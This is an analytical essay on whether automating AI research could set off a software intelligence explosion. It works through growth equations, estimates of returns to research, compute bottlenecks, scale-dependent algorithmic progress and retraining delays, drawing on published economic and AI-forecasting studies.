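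The three results agree, but they all assume that research effort matters. Both series rose so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating *λ* and *β* separately. When Erdil and colleagues repeated their fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative *λ*, which would mean that more research slows progress. They could not rule out, at the usual 5 per cent level, that research effort as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect.

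This weakens the evidence that ideas get harder to find, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Few people believe that research does nothing for productivity, and if *λ* is well above zero, the claim holds. But the claim then depends partly on that prior belief, and the economists' estimates of *r* are less reliable than the agreement among them suggests.

### When the output does the research

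So far *R* has come from outside the equation, as more people went into research. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*+*λ*</sup>

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. If *r* is greater than 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

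Diminishing returns therefore still exist when AI does the research, but their consequences change. With human researchers, an *r* of 0.3 allows steady growth as long as effort keeps rising, though that growth takes more effort than it would at a higher *r*. With AI researchers, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and a loop with an *r* of 0.3 would slow down soon after the initial boost from automation.

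Yudkowsky assumed that research never gets harder for the engineers who run on their own chips. Their speed *s* follows d*s*/d*t* = *s*<sup>2</sup>, which is the same equation with *λ* at 1 and *β* at zero. Rising difficulty is presumably one of the "usual items" that Hanson found missing. Adding it doesn't necessarily prevent the explosion, though, because with *λ* at 1 the acceleration disappears only when *β* reaches 1.

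Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is about the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by applying its thinking to its own design. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden summarise the report briefly in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". The width of that range suggests that this evidence provided very little information about the size of the returns.

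### A condition with three parts

Research effort need not rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the loop into three steps: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. They describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. With *C* for capability, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

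*r* × (elasticity of *R* to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1

The product does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If changing the scale makes *C* respond twice as strongly to algorithms, it also makes research effort respond half as strongly to *C*. This avoids the problem of scale that Chalmers raised.

The condition reduces to *r* > 1 when the last two elasticities multiply to 1, so that 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more research effort. That would happen if AI did all the research, nothing else limited it, and better algorithms only allowed more copies to run. If research also needs something that stays fixed, such as chips for experiments, the product is smaller. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency added only half a per cent to research effort, *r* would have to exceed 2. But the product could be larger than 1, because better algorithms make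 AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous.

The elasticities may change as the technology improves, so a loop can meet the condition for a time and then stop meeting it. Capabilities also might not keep pace with efficiency, which is what the condition describes. Cunningham and colleagues think capabilities probably will keep pace, because they have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude. Their rough calibration for 2026 puts the whole product below 1.

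### Ten doublings

A worked example shows how much depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. Suppose *R* is again proportional to *A*, and *β* is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.2, *λ* is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. For *r* = 0.8, *λ* is 0.4 and each takes about 7 per cent more. The table adds up these times, using the length of the first doubling as the unit.

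| Return to research | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Forty doublings (about a trillion-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| *r* = 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| *r* = 0.8 | 13.9 | 41.8 | 209 |

If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half months in the accelerating case and about fourteen in the slowing one. In either case, society would have roughly a year to adapt to another step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. People in the laboratory would also struggle to tell which case they were in, because measurement error could easily hide a 7 per cent difference between one doubling and the next.

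After forty doublings, or about the 12 orders of magnitude that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow for software, the cases no longer look alike. The accelerating loop takes 14 months to get that far, and the slowing one takes more than 17 years. In theory, the accelerating loop would complete infinitely many doublings within 15 months.

We can use these figures to test Yudkowsky's view that a closed loop will either fizzle or run away. He was right that exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, but growth looks much the same whether *r* is slightly below 1 or slightly above it. When *r* is 0.8, efficiency eventually grows as the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run but far from flat.

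Growth can also be gradual over a fairly wide range of *r*. Ten doublings take about 5 times as long as the first when *r* is 1.5, and about 25 times as long when it is 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the thousandfold gain takes roughly 5 to 25 years, well inside the range that Yudkowsky considered improbable.

His claim holds up better over a long range, or if research gets harder more steeply. With *β* at 1 instead of 0.5, ten doublings take 5.8 times as long as the first one if *r* is 1.2, and about 20 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The equation also doesn't specify how long the first doubling takes, and all the other times scale with it. A loop with an *r* of 0.8 and a first doubling of one week would be much more disruptive in its early stages than one with an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of a year.

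### How fast algorithms have improved

Any estimate of *r* for AI needs a figure for the pace of algorithmic progress, and the published figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. For all of a developer's methods together, Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated a factor of 3.5 a year in a 2025 paper, and Ho estimated a factor of 10 in 2026. Hans Gundlach and co-authors argued in 2025 that progress in pretraining depends on scale, with a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

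Calculating the return to research from these efficiency gains also requires the growth rate of research effort. Staff at the leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort has tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of each efficiency gain by the logarithm of 3 gives the following returns.

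| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied *r* if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and co-authors, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and co-authors (2024), pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, all methods | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), all methods | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. The result is exact only because two round numbers happen to match, so it doesn't show that AI research sits right on the threshold. The growth of effort is also uncertain, because headcounts include people who do no research and nobody outside the companies knows how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. For models released since 2024, even the amount of training computation is uncertain.

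### Estimates from other software

Other kinds of software have longer or clearer records. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computation, counting about 99 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating for chess players, as one doubling of efficiency. They estimated *r* at about 0.8. The record includes a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

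The amount of research behind those gains is hard to measure. The count could include only people working on leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in effort means a lower *r*. Some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may also have come from more computing power for experiments. For several other software fields, Erdil and colleagues had so little data that they used Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions.

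Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on this work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden then built on both. They consider computer vision the field with the best data. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency of training vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden adjust that figure in five steps for a future in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

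| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training vision systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable researchers, not just more of them | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, with easy new ideas to find at each size | 1.7 |
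| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their median assumptions are a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.25, which would give 2.4. They halve this to 1.2 because they attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to computation for experiments. The result therefore already allows for the fixed supply of experimental compute and can be compared directly with 1.

Every step involves a judgement. The first adjustment multiplies *r* by 2, a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The fall from 3 to 1.7 comes from the ratio between two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double, 9 months according to Epoch AI and 16 according to OpenAI. Changing any of the larger adjustments by a quarter could move the final figure to the other side of 1.

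Because *r* is uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1, which accounts for their estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate. They also made a more cautious calculation, which ignores gains in capability and counts only how many copies of an AI a developer can run, and got an *r* between 1 and 2.

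These estimates suggest that AI software has diminishing returns, but milder ones than the economy as a whole, where *r* is about 0.3. Economists are right to expect improvements to become harder to find, but they cannot apply the economy-wide value of *r* to AI. The estimates for AI fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Simulating the loop

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. It holds chips fixed and advances one doubling of software at a time, calculating after each doubling how long the next will take. Each run draws four quantities at random.

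| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles if parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 per cent of the runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in 18 per cent it made at least ten. Forethought measures a year's worth of progress by the recent overall rate, and attributes about half of that progress to more computation. With chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years' worth in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace.

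Much of this result comes from the assumed jump at the start. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, making three years' progress in one would take a speed-up of more than six, and 60 per cent of the assumed range lies above that. Ten years' progress in one would take a speed-up of 20, and 17 per cent of the range lies above that. These shares nearly match the simulated ones, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a whole year.

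The feedback loop makes more difference to short bursts of progress. Compressing three years of progress into four months takes a speed-up of 18. About 21 per cent of the range is above that figure, but the compression happened in 41 per cent of the simulated runs.

The size of the initial jump is partly guesswork. In one survey, five AI researchers gave estimates ranging from twofold to twentyfold for how much such systems would speed up overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden also warn that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. But when they simulated a gradual build-up, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because they also started the simulation earlier, with a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling.

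The ceiling determines how long any acceleration lasts. The model lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. By the model's own formula, the pace at that point is at most about a third higher than it was just after the initial jump, and it then declines. If *r* starts at 2.4, acceleration continues for almost three-fifths of the way. A typical run is a large jump followed by a modest acceleration and then a slowdown, which is quite different from both of Yudkowsky's outcomes.

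Nobody knows how efficient AI software can become before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training could become two to six orders of magnitude more efficient before it matches human learning, and another four to ten beyond that through improvements such as better-chosen data. The largest historical gain they found was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2. They say returns might fall sharply far below the ceiling or hold up until just before it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single order of magnitude.

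### Hardware and the wider economy

The slower loops through hardware can make up for a software loop with an *r* below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, extends the growth model to networks of technologies that improve one another and to feedback through the economy. Its main result, which Cunningham and colleagues use, is that growth accelerates if the combined strength of all the loops is greater than 1. This strength is the dominant eigenvalue of a square grid of elasticities, whose entries measure how strongly each technology speeds up each of the others.

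Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Neither field would accelerate alone, since 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent. The two fields accelerate together because this combined figure, the dominant eigenvalue, is above 1.

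The economic loops work similarly. More capable AI increases output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. One of these loops needs no new algorithms, because a developer can spend its revenue on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that something like this already happens inside individual firms.

### A model with explicit delays

In the growth equation, an improvement helps the next piece of research immediately. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay before a gain in capability makes later research more productive. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small additional gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, to a smaller one. If research effort is proportional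 to efficiency and the delay is zero, the reproduction number equals *r*.

The delay limits how fast gains can grow but doesn't change the threshold. However productive the research is, an additional gain cannot grow faster than ln(*N*)/*τ*, where *N* is the reproduction number and *τ* is the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the gain doubles every six months at best. Faster research can't exceed that limit unless developers also shorten the cycle. This quantifies Ord's point about a minimum time per generation.

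Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that he says are not forecasts. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level he labels artificial general intelligence, and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Feedback that never reaches the threshold still shortens the second period to 53 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, the second period lasts less than six months. In every case the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 as AI approaches the limits of the current research paradigm, although a new paradigm could raise it again. Nobody has directly measured how strong the feedback is or how steeply research gets harder, so these timelines reflect his assumptions.

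He also models several developers as a network, which leads to another eigenvalue condition. If improvements spread easily between laboratories, the group can be above the threshold even though each laboratory alone is below it. In his scenarios, an open network takes 2.8 years to get from general intelligence to superintelligence, and a group of secretive laboratories takes 6.1 years.

In Burtsev's basic model, more spending or more human researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. Telling the two apart would require measuring how much each generation of AI adds to the research behind the next.

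## Computing power as a limit on better algorithms

The growth equation puts everything that goes into research into a single quantity, *R*. In an AI laboratory, *R* includes both the researchers who think of ideas and write code and the chips that run experiments to test those ideas. Full automation would multiply the number of researchers, but in a feedback loop that improves only software, the number of chips stays the same.

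Limited computing power gives sceptics their strongest economic objection. Nobody can reliably tell from a description whether a new learning algorithm will beat the old one, so somebody has to train a model with it. A million AI researchers might well use the available chips more carefully than a few thousand humans do, and progress would jump. It would then slow down, because adding researchers would no longer help once they were using the chips as well as possible, and each further improvement would take more experiments than the last as ideas got harder to find.

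Experiments already use most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went on training that did not directly produce a released model.

### How far labour can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With *L* for research labour and *E* for experimental compute, research effort is

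*R* = [*αE*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute. The exponent *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and unlimited labour brings unlimited research. If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative and the inputs are complements. In that case, as *L* grows, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero and *R* rises towards a ceiling of *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>*E*.

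Tom Davidson applies the formula to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where *R* is the pace of software progress. If the two weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and today's pace is 1, then a *ρ* of −1 gives a ceiling of 0.5<sup>−1</sup>, or twice today's pace. The table shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling for several values of *ρ*.

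| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI had raised the objection using a *ρ* of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. They argued that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency rose tenfold. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of *ρ* for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

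The ceilings also depend on the weights. At today's quantities, a firm that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute made up the rest, its weight would be two-thirds, and the three ceilings would fall from 2, 5.7 and 32 to 1.5, 2.8 and 7.6.

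A ceiling on *R* limits how fast algorithms can improve, and they would not keep improving at that speed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in three cases. If labour and compute are substitutes, the usual condition applies: *r* must be above 1. In the borderline case, where *σ* is 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, which is why Davidson and Houlden halved their figure of 2.4. If the inputs are complements, *β* would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

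### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate *σ* from what AI developers buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a firm can replace researchers with compute, the more compute per employee it should buy in response. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should hardly change its mix. The slope of compute per employee against the relative price, both in logarithms, is therefore an estimate of *σ*.

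Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one firm in one year. Headcounts come from a business database. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each firm was probably using.

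In the baseline version, *σ* is 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve, so it counts how many near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. Here *σ* is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

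The opposite results come from the same shift in firms' spending towards compute. A unit of computation became cheaper, so spending a larger share of the budget on it looks like substituting compute for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Spending a larger share on experiments as their relative price rises suggests that firms can't easily replace them with researchers.

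Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had been constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second version estimates how firms substitute between labour and an input that is assumed not to vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

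They repeated the analysis without the 2024 data, with DeepMind alone, and in several other ways. The two versions always disagreed, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline *σ* fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of the line. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the models they are building.

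### Ways around a shortage of chips

Davidson thinks compute will hold AI research back less than the manufacturing estimates imply, partly because applying them to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Economists have typically observed the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, and automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The CES formula supports his point. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour raises output by a third if *ρ* is −1 and by 41 per cent if *ρ* is 0. Ordinary data can hardly distinguish these two increases, but if *ρ* is −1, output can never more than double however much labour is added, while if *ρ* is 0 it can grow without limit.

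He also points out that long-run estimates of *ρ* tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might plan a laboratory's reorganisation in days, but they would still have to test the new way of working on the chips they already had.

His more specific replies are about what abundant researchers would do with a fixed supply of computation.

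If researchers can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, this speeds up progress only once and does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Practitioners also report that these predictions often fail. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Other innovations look bad in small runs but work in large ones. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have seemed a waste of time.

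**AI could choose experiments better.** Good researchers avoid hopeless ideas, design tests that settle a question, and stop failing runs early. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. That alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 for a *ρ* of −0.4. These are guesses by people in the field, but economic estimates based on the number of workers leave out the workers' quality. There is also some evidence from AI agents. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports that a system that plans how to allocate its research attempts scored higher with fewer attempts than a comparison system on a set of code optimisation tasks. An attempt includes running the experiment, so fewer attempts should mean less computation, but the comparison did not hold chip hours equal.

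**AI could write more efficient code.** Software that uses the chips twice as efficiently doubles the number of experiments they can run. This reply works only up to a point, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour diminished much less, with each 1 per cent gain in speed costing roughly $2,500. The data on the agents' gains come from a single run, and stronger agents may get further.

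**Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs.** When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. Doubling both inputs to the CES formula doubles *R* whatever the value of *ρ*, so the ceiling disappears and the condition goes back to *r* > 1.

The conclusion then depends on the phrase "at a given level of capability". If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the leading model, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because they enlarge the effective size of the leading model and of the experiments equally. In response, Davidson points to the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept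 improving. He argues that if such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed.

That argument works only if the improvements measured over the decade came from new discoveries. If efficiency rose partly because developers used a few existing algorithms in ever larger training runs, it could have kept rising while discovery slowed.

Davidson thinks *ρ* probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, largely from thinking through such options and talking to AI researchers, and because developers need only one route around the shortage to work. On his numbers, compute would hardly interfere early on but could stop an explosion after several orders of magnitude. This understates the early effect, since a thousandfold increase in labour already gives only a third of the speed at −0.2 that it gives at 0. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training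 compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

### Testing it directly

Existing data can't settle the matter, so Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that researchers should run experiments instead of relying on it. In the most direct design, a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu have said they plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI agents as the labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

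Asking about a doubling would probably reveal little about *ρ*, for the same reason that the manufacturing data reveal little. AI agents are more promising because a laboratory can multiply them a hundredfold. With an increase that large, the predictions differ clearly, ranging from twice today's pace if *ρ* is −1 to ten times if it is 0.

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they would like to have. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a test that varied the chips but kept the agent the same. OpenAI's Codex agent carried out eight research projects on weaker chips, then repeated them on a group of H100s. The papers it produced on the H100s were no better, and their score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the bottleneck was the agent's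 poor design of experiments, not compute.

This is useful evidence about agents in early 2026, but it does not refute the sceptics. Skill and computing power are complementary inputs to research, so adding more of the one that is already plentiful achieves little. More chips would therefore do little for a weak researcher who already has enough, whereas the sceptics are worried about excellent researchers who have too few.

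The opposite test would fix the chips and vary the researcher. *TasteVal* (2026) has a suitable design, in which an AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The system gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time. If better researchers got far more out of those 40 hours, labour could replace chips at that scale. Experiments that fit on one chip would not show whether the same is true near the frontier.

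Theorists often set the question aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future research.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

A shortage of chips could also limit how much a better algorithm helps once found. The usual definition of algorithmic efficiency treats an improvement as a fixed multiplier, so an algorithm ten times as efficient in a small run is ten times as efficient in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

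They began by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten, whereas Ho's 2024 study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The total was still below 100-fold after adding rough figures from other research for better data and other changes they had not tested.

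Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes with old and new architectures. They mainly compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending both trends to the size of training runs in 2023 gave the following breakdown.

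| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% | |

Two scale-dependent improvements thus account for 88 per cent of the total. For small training runs, progress over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain implied by Moore's Law.

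This affects the estimates of *r*. If a developer adopts one scale-dependent algorithm and makes no further discoveries, but trains a larger model every year, the developer's measured efficiency relative to the LSTM still rises every year. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of growing models with a modern variant of the Transformer would appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency against the LSTM, but nothing against an ordinary Transformer. An economist who divided the first figure by the growth in research effort would credit researchers with gains that came from buying chips, and that would stop in a feedback loop with a fixed supply of chips.

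The evidence has a serious weakness because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extending the trends across several orders of magnitude of computation. Ho, commenting on an earlier version of the paper that put the total gain above 20,000-fold, called this kind of extrapolation heroic. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs for large runs than Transformers, which may exaggerate the gap. But the two improvements still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25 per cent. Their study stops in 2023 and does not cover reasoning models or other advances in later stages of training.

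Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale dependence would do to a software loop. With *T* for training compute, the standard assumption is that capability is *C* = *A* × *T*. They replace it with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. Capability stays at *T*<sup>2</sup> until the developer can train on more compute, however much the AI researchers improve the algorithms. The response of capability to algorithms drops from one to zero, so the three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration fails at any value of *r*.

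A developer with a fixed stock of chips could still enlarge a final training run by using compute from its experiments. If final runs take only a tenth of its research compute, it could make one run up to ten times as large, which would raise the ceiling in this formula a hundredfold. It would have to stop its experiments, and it could do this only once.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs were getting larger, an effect economists call directed technical change. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. But academics with small budgets had this incentive throughout the decade, and progress at small scale was still slow. This is only moderate evidence against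 the explanation, because academics also had far fewer people and resources than the big developers.

Ho estimates that software progress is tenfold a year (with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50). This is higher than most models of the software loop assume and, taken alone, would make an explosion more likely. But those models also ignore gains that came from larger training runs, so they overstate the returns to research. Ho is not convinced that scale dependence explains everything. Capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he attributes that mainly to better data, which might not face the same limit. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, and he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 per cent. That is within Davidson's range for almost the same outcome,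 so their forecasts differ less than their arguments do.

### The time a training run takes

Even with enough chips, each new learning algorithm requires a training run, which causes a delay of about three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson asks how much this delay matters.

His first calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. His median estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster instead of a more capable model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead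 of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

A small simulation gives much longer delays. It starts with a sudden jump to software progress about ten times as fast as today's, while training runs are still long. Half the training compute goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model. In reality, capability would reach some other limit instead.

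| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 (with a faster start) | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. With training runs of 100 days, Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. His two calculations differ in whether the developer has already shortened its runs, which it probably would have done if it automated research gradually, but not if it did so abruptly. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's later simulation for Forethought, some software progress is used to speed up training, and this did not change the broad conclusions.

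Some improvements avoid the delay. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a finished model take effect at once.

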